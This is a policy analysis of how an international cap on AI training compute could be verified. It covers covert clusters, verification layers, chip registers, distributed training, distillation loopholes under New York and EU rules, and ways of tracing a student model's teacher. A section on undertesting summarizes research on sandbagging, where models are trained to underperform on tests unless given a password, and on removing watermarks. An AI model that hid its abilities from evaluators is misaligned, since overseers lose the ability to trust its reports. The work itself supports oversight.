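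But an undetected violation of a low cap also does less harm. A run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model that *Keep the Future Human* would let people train openly, because its cap is a hundred times higher. Easier detection is a weak argument for a high cap if that cap permits the models that inspectors would be looking for under a lower one.

A covert teacher also has to be better than the models anyone can download, some of which were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This used to suggest that a covert run would need 10^26 FLOP or more. McCandlish's disclosure about this year's Claude models suggests that a developer who knows the latest methods may now need considerably less.

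Few people know how to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, who headed an Amazon research lab and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. The draft would let the United States and China interview such researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A secret project without any of these researchers would probably waste much of its computing time.

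Retraining an existing model takes the least computation. The draft limits such training to 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100-equivalents would reach in 12 days.

### Hidden clusters and hidden work

A covert run could use an undeclared cluster or unreported time on a declared one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems. Inspectors must check for both, and must also check that developers' declarations are true and that the declared work follows the rules. A violator will exploit the weakest of these four checks, so perfecting the other three adds little.

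Declared clusters are easy to find, but they can exceed the cap too quickly for occasional visits to catch. A cluster with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the draft's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP in under two minutes and the cap in under three hours. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification, and operators must switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify.

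The checks also have to be precise. If inspectors could account for 99% of the computation in a data center of that size, the remaining 1% would equal 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in four months. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. They limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months. That scope includes runs that break a 10^27 FLOP cap but excludes many that break a 10^24 FLOP cap.

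### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Flaws in the chips' security |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
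| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the chips did no more work than declared | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

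The first three are not ready. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. Some flaws are built into the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances, violators could probably get around all three technical layers.

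The other three layers need no new hardware and could start almost immediately. They would also strengthen the technical layers, because tampering with chips or sensors requires people, any of whom might reveal it.

Verification could also expose secrets. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would declare their weights, training data and code, which are their most valuable assets. The proposed remedy is to run the tests on a secure computer that both sides have vetted and that releases only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal such secrets. A government's willingness to sign may depend on this. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, which introduces a longer study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), notes that the political feasibility of an agreement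 can depend on whether states can verify it.

### What can satellites and inspectors see?

Satellites and power records are most effective at detecting large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a large building and its own substation, and it gives off a lot of heat. Only about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so intelligence agencies could check them one by one. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center. A 1,000-chip cluster draws only about 1.3 megawatts, so it would be much harder to detect.

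Power use also becomes a weaker signal as chips improve. If performance per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, matching the performance of a cluster that needs 13 megawatts today will take about two megawatts in four years. The draft bans research into more efficient AI chips partly because they would make data centers easier to conceal.

Inside a data center, software can try to recognize training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion. Even with 95% accuracy, the software might misjudge one harmless job in 20, which would give inspectors 50 false alarms a day at a data center running 1,000 such jobs daily. Power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study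 has reported how often relying on them would cause false alarms.

Physical inspections are more conclusive, since anyone inside a data center can see what it is, but inspectors first have to choose which building to visit. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. An operator would not have time to clear out a large cluster unseen, but could easily copy a model.

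A bigger weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council. At first the only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A state under suspicion should lose its vote on whether it is inspected.

Baker and colleagues class satellite images, inspections for hidden clusters and workload recognition as supplements, because a determined violator could evade each one. These measures can still push a violator into steps that more people would know about.

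### How many people can keep a secret?

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini paper. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a covert run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94% with 287 insiders and 26% with 30. The real chance could be much lower, because a violator would choose loyal people and watch them closely.

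The number of people needed may also fall as AI takes over more engineering work. Baker and colleagues expect that organizations would still need managers and people to build and maintain data centers, but a project with a few dozen insiders is far harder to expose than one with a thousand.

Whistleblowers also need to know what their employer has declared, because a technician might otherwise work on a prohibited run without realizing it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting staff see some of the employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families but no reward. Scher and colleagues worry that payments could look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

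### Registers and smuggled chips

A chip register would make a hidden cluster harder to assemble. The draft gives members 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. They must then update the list at least every 90 days and get approval for each transfer. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because few companies make them.

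Existing chips are the harder problem. In a more detailed timetable, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest would take up to two years. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so authorities would find it just in time, but a cluster of 900 could finish in 13 days, well before the same day-100 deadline.

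Smuggling shows how many chips can escape notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents. A register would have to list 99.85% of those 660,000 to leave fewer than 1,000 unaccounted for. A few thousand missing chips would be less dangerous if they were scattered among many owners, but inspectors could not assume they were.

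"Smuggled" here means hidden from American authorities. Chinese authorities may know where many of these chips are, and the chips' owners would have less reason to hide them from a government whose export laws they hadn't broken. If China joined an agreement, the hard part would be convincing the United States that China's count was complete. Sales records, interviews and intelligence on the black market could help verify the count.

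The draft also suggests buying chips from owners or paying them to keep their chips in a monitored building. This seems worth trying early, because buying a small cluster is probably cheap compared with searching for it, and most owners presumably want to run AI services rather than break a treaty.

### Training spread over many sites

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (MIRI, 2026) finds that a developer could train a prohibited model on many small clusters, each below the size that requires registration. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware costs under $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25, that is about three times the cost of using a single site.

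These figures are extrapolations, since the largest published run of the kind Rahman simulates used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI cap. Rahman estimates that 10^26 FLOP spread over small sites would produce a model only about as good as 2 × 10^25 FLOP used efficiently at one site, though the exact figure is uncertain. With the same training methods, a $3.8 billion project might produce a teacher no better than Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone can download. The finding is more worrying for low caps, because a violation would cost little and the loss of quality would be small.

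Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
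| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The original draft measured a cluster only by its speed, but memory determines how large a model each site can hold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that under this limit a violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers fall well below the limit.

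It does much less to stop anyone from running a teacher in secret, because a one-terabyte model still fits.

More sites mean more purchases and more technicians, so the limit also gives investigators more to trace and increases the number of potential whistleblowers. MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. This conclusion is convincing for a project costing billions, but less so for one that costs $2 million and might involve only a few people.

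The MIRI researchers also disagree about whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for checking on other states, whatever the size of the cluster. Rahman rates them low, which looks more realistic when the state can vet its staff and stop them from leaving the country. Rewards might help against private groups. Rahman suggests a program for prohibited training runs similar to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the US Senate and would pay people who report violations of chip export rules.

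### When the run has already ended

Article IV of the MIRI draft requires a member that discovers a prohibited run to report it and halt it "if it is ongoing". The draft doesn't say what should happen to a finished model. The Executive Council could demand more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities, take away its hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend Protective Actions, but these must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has ceased, which would already be true of a finished training run.

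Taking the hardware would prevent the next run but wouldn't recover the teacher, because nobody can prove that a developer has surrendered every copy of a model. The council could probably forbid the violator from running the model, but it would struggle to enforce that ban if the violator used small clusters.

Inspectors' speed matters most just after the run ends. If they arrive before the developer has trained any students, they may be able to seize the teacher's weights and any stored outputs while still in one place. They could have very little time, since 16 H100s can train a useful student in little more than a day. Once students are in circulation, many will belong to people who broke no rule, and inspectors may not be able to link them to the teacher.

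The draft's dispute procedure is too slow to secure a finished model, because a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A challenge inspection doesn't have to wait for that procedure, but the Executive Council must first approve the inspection, and the host then has up to 24 hours to open the site. If there is credible evidence of a finished model, inspectors should be allowed to secure the site at once and hear the member's explanation later.

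Some evidence of a covert run remains after it ends, such as purchase records and electricity bills, and a former employee may speak up years later. For declared data centers, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun random segments of past training to check the developer's account. This works only if developers keep their records, so an agreement should require them to do so for several years.

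Investigators would then have to decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. If a company carried out a covert run, the host government would have a good defense if it had reported the run promptly, but staying silent would invite suspicion that it had known.

The threat of late discovery can still deter a company, which has property to lose and executives who could go to prison. It would do less to deter a government that wanted the teacher for its own use. Either way, the threat is stronger if keeping an illegally trained model is itself a violation, however long ago the run ended. The 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil already bans possession of any model above its ceiling. Negotiators could add lighter penalties for a violator who hands over the weights and stored outputs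 and names every student trained on them, since no one else may know which models those are.

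## Can rules aimed at the student catch what rules aimed at the teacher miss?

Rules aimed at the student can catch some models whose teachers nobody controls, but only when inspectors examine the student or its training data. Inspectors would never see most small distillation runs. Testing the student's abilities covers the most cases, but it can only happen after the student has been trained.

A regulator could count the teacher's computation as part of the student's, inspect how the developer trained the student, test what the student can do, or try to identify the teacher from the student's behavior. The table shows how well each of these four kinds of rule would work for each of the four sources of teachers.

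| Rule | Pre-cap model | Exempt facility | Non-member state | Covert run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the teacher | Works if the developer names it | Works, since the license records its size | Size often unknown | No declared teacher to count |
| Inspect the training | Can find known text in reported runs | Can compare data with the facility's archive | Can find text from published models | May find text with no credible source |
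| Test the student | Works if inspectors get the student | Same | Same | Same |
| Trace the teacher | Possible with a copy of the model | Possible, and a watermark helps | Possible if the weights are public | No model to compare with |

### New York's short-lived distillation clause

New York enacted a rule aimed at student models in December 2025 and repealed it the following March. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered two kinds of frontier model: any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any student distilled from such a model, if the student's own final training run cost more than $5 million.

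The $5 million price would have made the clause useless under a low cap. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so training a student up to the MIRI cap of 10^24 would cost about $700,000.

The definition of distillation was narrow too. It covered only "supervised" learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one with similar abilities. A teacher of the student's own size would not have counted, although such teachers sometimes work best. A student that learned only one of its teacher's skills might not have counted either. The clause also applied only to students of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer had distilled such a model into a small one and then used that to teach another, the clause would not have covered the second student.

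The law firm BurgherGray objected that the clause was too broad. Its *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the example of a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and would have to meet the full set of safety duties. But the 2025 text placed those duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so this startup would have been exempt.

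The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It counts the compute used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer who further trains a model above 10^26 operations must therefore include the operations already used to train it, but a developer who trains a separate student on that model's answers does not. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition comes almost word for word from California's law, so neither state now counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

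### What the European Union counts

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation but doesn't mention the training of the model that generates the data. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that developers need not count.

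Developers have to count the teacher's inference if the text it generates is not public, even for text they discard. If a teacher writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the inference for all 100 counts. Inference used to generate publicly accessible text doesn't count, because the Commission accepts that such text may be indistinguishable from other public text.

This leaves two gaps. A developer who buys answers from a closed model usually doesn't know the model's size, so can only guess how much computation the answers took. A developer could also publish the answers before training on them, which would appear to exclude the computation used to generate them from the total.

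*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, instead proposes counting computation that updates the student's weights directly or creates training material tailored to the student's current state. On-policy distillation would count because the teacher responds to each of the student's attempts. Generating a fixed set of answers would not count if other developers could reuse it. Yet fixed sets of trajectories produced some of the largest gains described earlier.

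### One student under eight rules

The hypothetical 8-billion-parameter student from the first section shows how much these choices matter. It learns from 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 10 billion tokens of private answers from a 100-billion-parameter teacher, which this time took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student's training and the teacher's inference together take about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training would cost about $500,000 at the rental price assumed above.

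| Rule | Figure that counts | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | $500,000 | $5 million | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Not a frontier model |
| EU guidelines | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ordinary duties only |
| EU threshold divided by ten | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Ordinary duties only |
| EU threshold applied to the teacher | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Full duties |
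| *Keep the Future Human*, teacher added | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Permitted, but must register |
| MIRI cap | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Permitted with approval |
| MIRI cap divided by ten | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. Applying full duties to every student of an above-threshold teacher would cover this student, but lowering the EU threshold tenfold would just miss it. Counting discarded answers would rarely change the EU result, because the teacher would have to generate about 4,600 tokens for each one the developer kept to reach 10^25 FLOP.

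Under the MIRI cap, the tenfold reduction would ban this student. That may be stricter than the evidence supports, since controlled experiments suggest that a teacher improves a student's general ability about as much as doubling the student's compute. But even if the cap were only halved for distilled models, to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, this student would exceed it.

A developer can avoid rules aimed at the student more easily by starting from a published model. If the developer downloads an 8-billion-parameter model instead of pretraining one, the distillation run takes only 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. That would comply with the MIRI draft's post-training limit even if negotiators cut the limit to a tenth. The run would also use less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's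 duties only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute.

### Teachers of teachers

Any rule that counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total must specify how many generations of teachers to include. Suppose a developer distills a 10^26 FLOP teacher into a model trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, then uses that model to teach a second student trained with the same amount. If only the direct teacher counts, the second student's total is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth of what it would be with the first teacher included. Counting every ancestor closes this gap but would put many ordinary models over a low cap. It would also be hard to apply, because developers often can't know the full ancestry of a model they download, and some would have a strong incentive not to find out.

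The rule works best for exempt facilities, because inspectors already know how much computation went into each teacher and who received its answers. For a published pre-cap model, the computation figure can come from the developer's records or outside estimates, with the large errors described earlier. A developer in a non-member country may never disclose it. The agreement could then treat any teacher whose training computation is unknown as above the cap, which would be simple but would penalize the use of many harmless foreign models.

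The rule is weakest against covert teachers, because a developer who hides a training run is unlikely to declare the resulting model as a parent. However, the European Commission treats a model as on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service" to others. This could arguably give regulators authority over a hidden teacher that is never sold and is used only to train the company's products, but someone would first have to reveal that it exists.

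### Inspecting the student's training

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's technical body could restrict distillation through its list of approved methods. It could publish a list of permitted teachers, made up of models trained within the cap and older models that add nothing new. A complete ban would be needlessly harsh, because companies routinely distill their own models to make them cheaper to run.

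Inspectors would receive the training code and data in advance and would have to find the forbidden text in them. In the example above, the teacher's answers make up less than 0.1% of the text the student is trained on. If the code loads a separate dataset for the last stage of training, inspectors would know where to look. They could search that dataset for passages from known collections, such as the published DeepSeek-R1 solutions, or from an exempt facility's archive. But a search for exact matches would miss answers that had been reworded.

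Even reading all the training data might not be enough, because data can pass on traits that an inspector cannot see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that favored owls. The student came to favor owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, so it is unlikely to transfer broad skills between unrelated models.

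The EU already requires a milder, public form of disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content that includes synthetic data among the sources, according to the European Commission. The rule also covers open-weight models. The form asks providers to list each dataset under only one category, except for synthetic data, as the completed summary for *Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows. To help enforce a cap, a confidential version would need to state which model wrote each dataset, how many tokens it contains, and which account or copy of the weights produced the text.

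Such records are most useful where the teacher is covert. An honest developer with ten billion tokens of expert software work should have invoices, server logs or a download link showing where the tokens came from. If the records list a permitted teacher, inspectors can run that teacher on a sample of the prompts and check whether its work is of similar quality. A large mismatch would justify a search.

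None of this covers runs below the reporting level, which include most of the software-repair and command-line projects described earlier. Covering a 30-billion-parameter student trained on 500 trajectories would require lowering the level more than 3,000-fold, and inspectors would then have to review huge numbers of class projects and routine business jobs.

Cloud companies could help close part of the gap. Their billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer uses, Ansari notes, so the companies could report a customer who does dozens of runs just below the limit. But the records don't show what text a customer trained on, and they don't cover chips that a developer owns or rents from another company.

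### Testing what the student can do

An ability test applies equally to all four sources, because the inspector doesn't need to know which model was the teacher. It also directly addresses the cap's purpose.

Lawmakers have drafted rules that can cover a model because of its abilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the final bill dropped this wording. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to order evaluations, require a company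 to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A cap would need a lower standard than the EU's, because a small student could be far weaker than the world's best model and still be stronger than anything developers could otherwise make within the cap. The natural comparison is with the best permitted and publicly available models, which inspectors would have to retest regularly as methods improve.

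Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. For general ability, this would detect distillation poorly. Suppose inspectors compare the student above with last year's models. If efficiency triples each year, an honest developer with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP should now match last year's 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP models. If efficiency grows twentyfold, the same developer should match last year's 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP models. Inspectors could not distinguish the doubling that a teacher typically provides from differences within that range.

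Large gains on one task are easier to see but harder to interpret. Erben and colleagues point out that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on synthetic data, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. Good data from a permitted source, or extended reinforcement learning, can produce gains that look much like those from a forbidden teacher. A surprising score is therefore a good reason to ask for the training records, but it doesn't prove a violation.

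### Undertesting and lateness

A student can also be more capable than its test results suggest. Testers may accidentally underestimate a model by giving it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions, or a developer may hide its abilities on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to perform badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. An inspector without the password would have seen a weaker model than the one its owner could use.

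In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues locked models' abilities behind passwords, then tried to recover them without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore an ability fully. Inspectors could find some hidden abilities this way, so they should be able to train a copy of the student as well as question it. They would need either its weights or supervised access at the developer's site. They would also need to guess which skills might be missing, since demonstrations of software repair may not bring out a hidden skill in biology.

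The student has to be tested before release, because even a perfect test comes too late once the model is public. The agreement also has to cover internal use, because a private student can do harm or teach other models even if it is never released.

Inspectors can't test every model. Hugging Face listed more than a million at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Erben and colleagues suggest that European regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because thorough evaluation takes so much work. Under a cap, inspectors could also test widely used models and those with surprising scores, but they would probably never test a student that someone trains quietly for private use.

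### Tracing the teacher from its student

A student model picks up its teacher's writing patterns as well as its skills, and those patterns may reveal which model taught it. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained students to summarize, answer questions and follow instructions, then tried to identify each student's teacher from a short list using only the models' outputs. Shared words and phrases were unreliable. Grammar worked better, because students tended to reuse their teachers' sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

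The main limitation is the short list of candidate teachers. Inspectors can generate comparison text from a pre-cap or foreign model if they have its weights, and from an exempt model if its operator helps. But a covert teacher wouldn't be on the list. A test that always names a listed model would then name the one whose writing is most similar to the covert teacher's, which could send investigators to an innocent company.

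A related method tests whether one model was derived from another's weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models, using unrelated models to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. Their test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. This would help inspectors show that a supposedly new student is a modified old model, which matters for the MIRI draft's post-training limit. The test provides weaker evidence about distillation, because a student can learn from a teacher without sharing its weights.

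Watermarks can make the evidence much stronger. A watermarked teacher slightly favors certain tokens, chosen with a secret key, so its text contains more of them than chance would produce. A student trained on enough of that text acquires the same bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect watermarked text when it made up only 5% of the training text, with a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 100,000 trials. Inspectors need the key for this test, but not the teacher itself.

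An exempt facility's license could require it to watermark every answer and give inspectors a copy of the key. Watermarking is less promising for the other three sources, because anyone running a published model can turn the watermark off, a company in a non-member state may not want to add one, and the operator of a covert run certainly wouldn't.

A student model can also lose the watermark it inherits from its teacher. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two methods that removed it. One reworded the teacher's text in a targeted way before training. The other adjusted the student's token choices after training, and this second method preserved what the student had learned. A watermark will therefore catch careless users of an exempt model more often than determined ones, and its absence is very weak evidence that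 a student wasn't trained on such a model's output.

### The burden on ordinary developers

False alarms would be a serious problem if inspectors tested models in bulk. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 models had a forbidden teacher, and a tracing test caught 85% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 850 violators and 990 innocent models. If inspectors used the test only where they had other evidence, such as an unexplained dataset or a surprising score, a much larger share of the flagged models would be violators.

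Models from innocent developers may also contain real traces of a forbidden teacher. Much web text now comes from AI, and a developer who collects billions of pages can't tell which model wrote each one. A rule that treated every such trace as distillation would make it almost impossible to train lawfully on the public web. It would most hurt universities and small companies, which can't afford to buy clean data or pay experts to contest an accusation.

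The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data avoids this problem, but under a cap it would also let violators make a teacher's answers exempt by publishing them. An agreement could exempt text that a developer collects incidentally while still counting any dataset that the developer generated, bought, or knew came from a forbidden teacher. Intent is hard to prove, but the form of the data helps, because a few model-written pages scattered through a web crawl look quite different from 200,000 complete records of one model repairing software.

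The duties could also grow with the size of the run. A small project might only need to keep a list of its datasets and teachers for a few years and produce it on request. Larger runs already need approval under the MIRI draft, so naming their teachers would add little work. Penalties should require evidence beyond a statistical match, such as purchase records, the dataset itself or a witness. A developer who could show where the data came from would then have a straightforward defense if a tracing test pointed to the wrong teacher.
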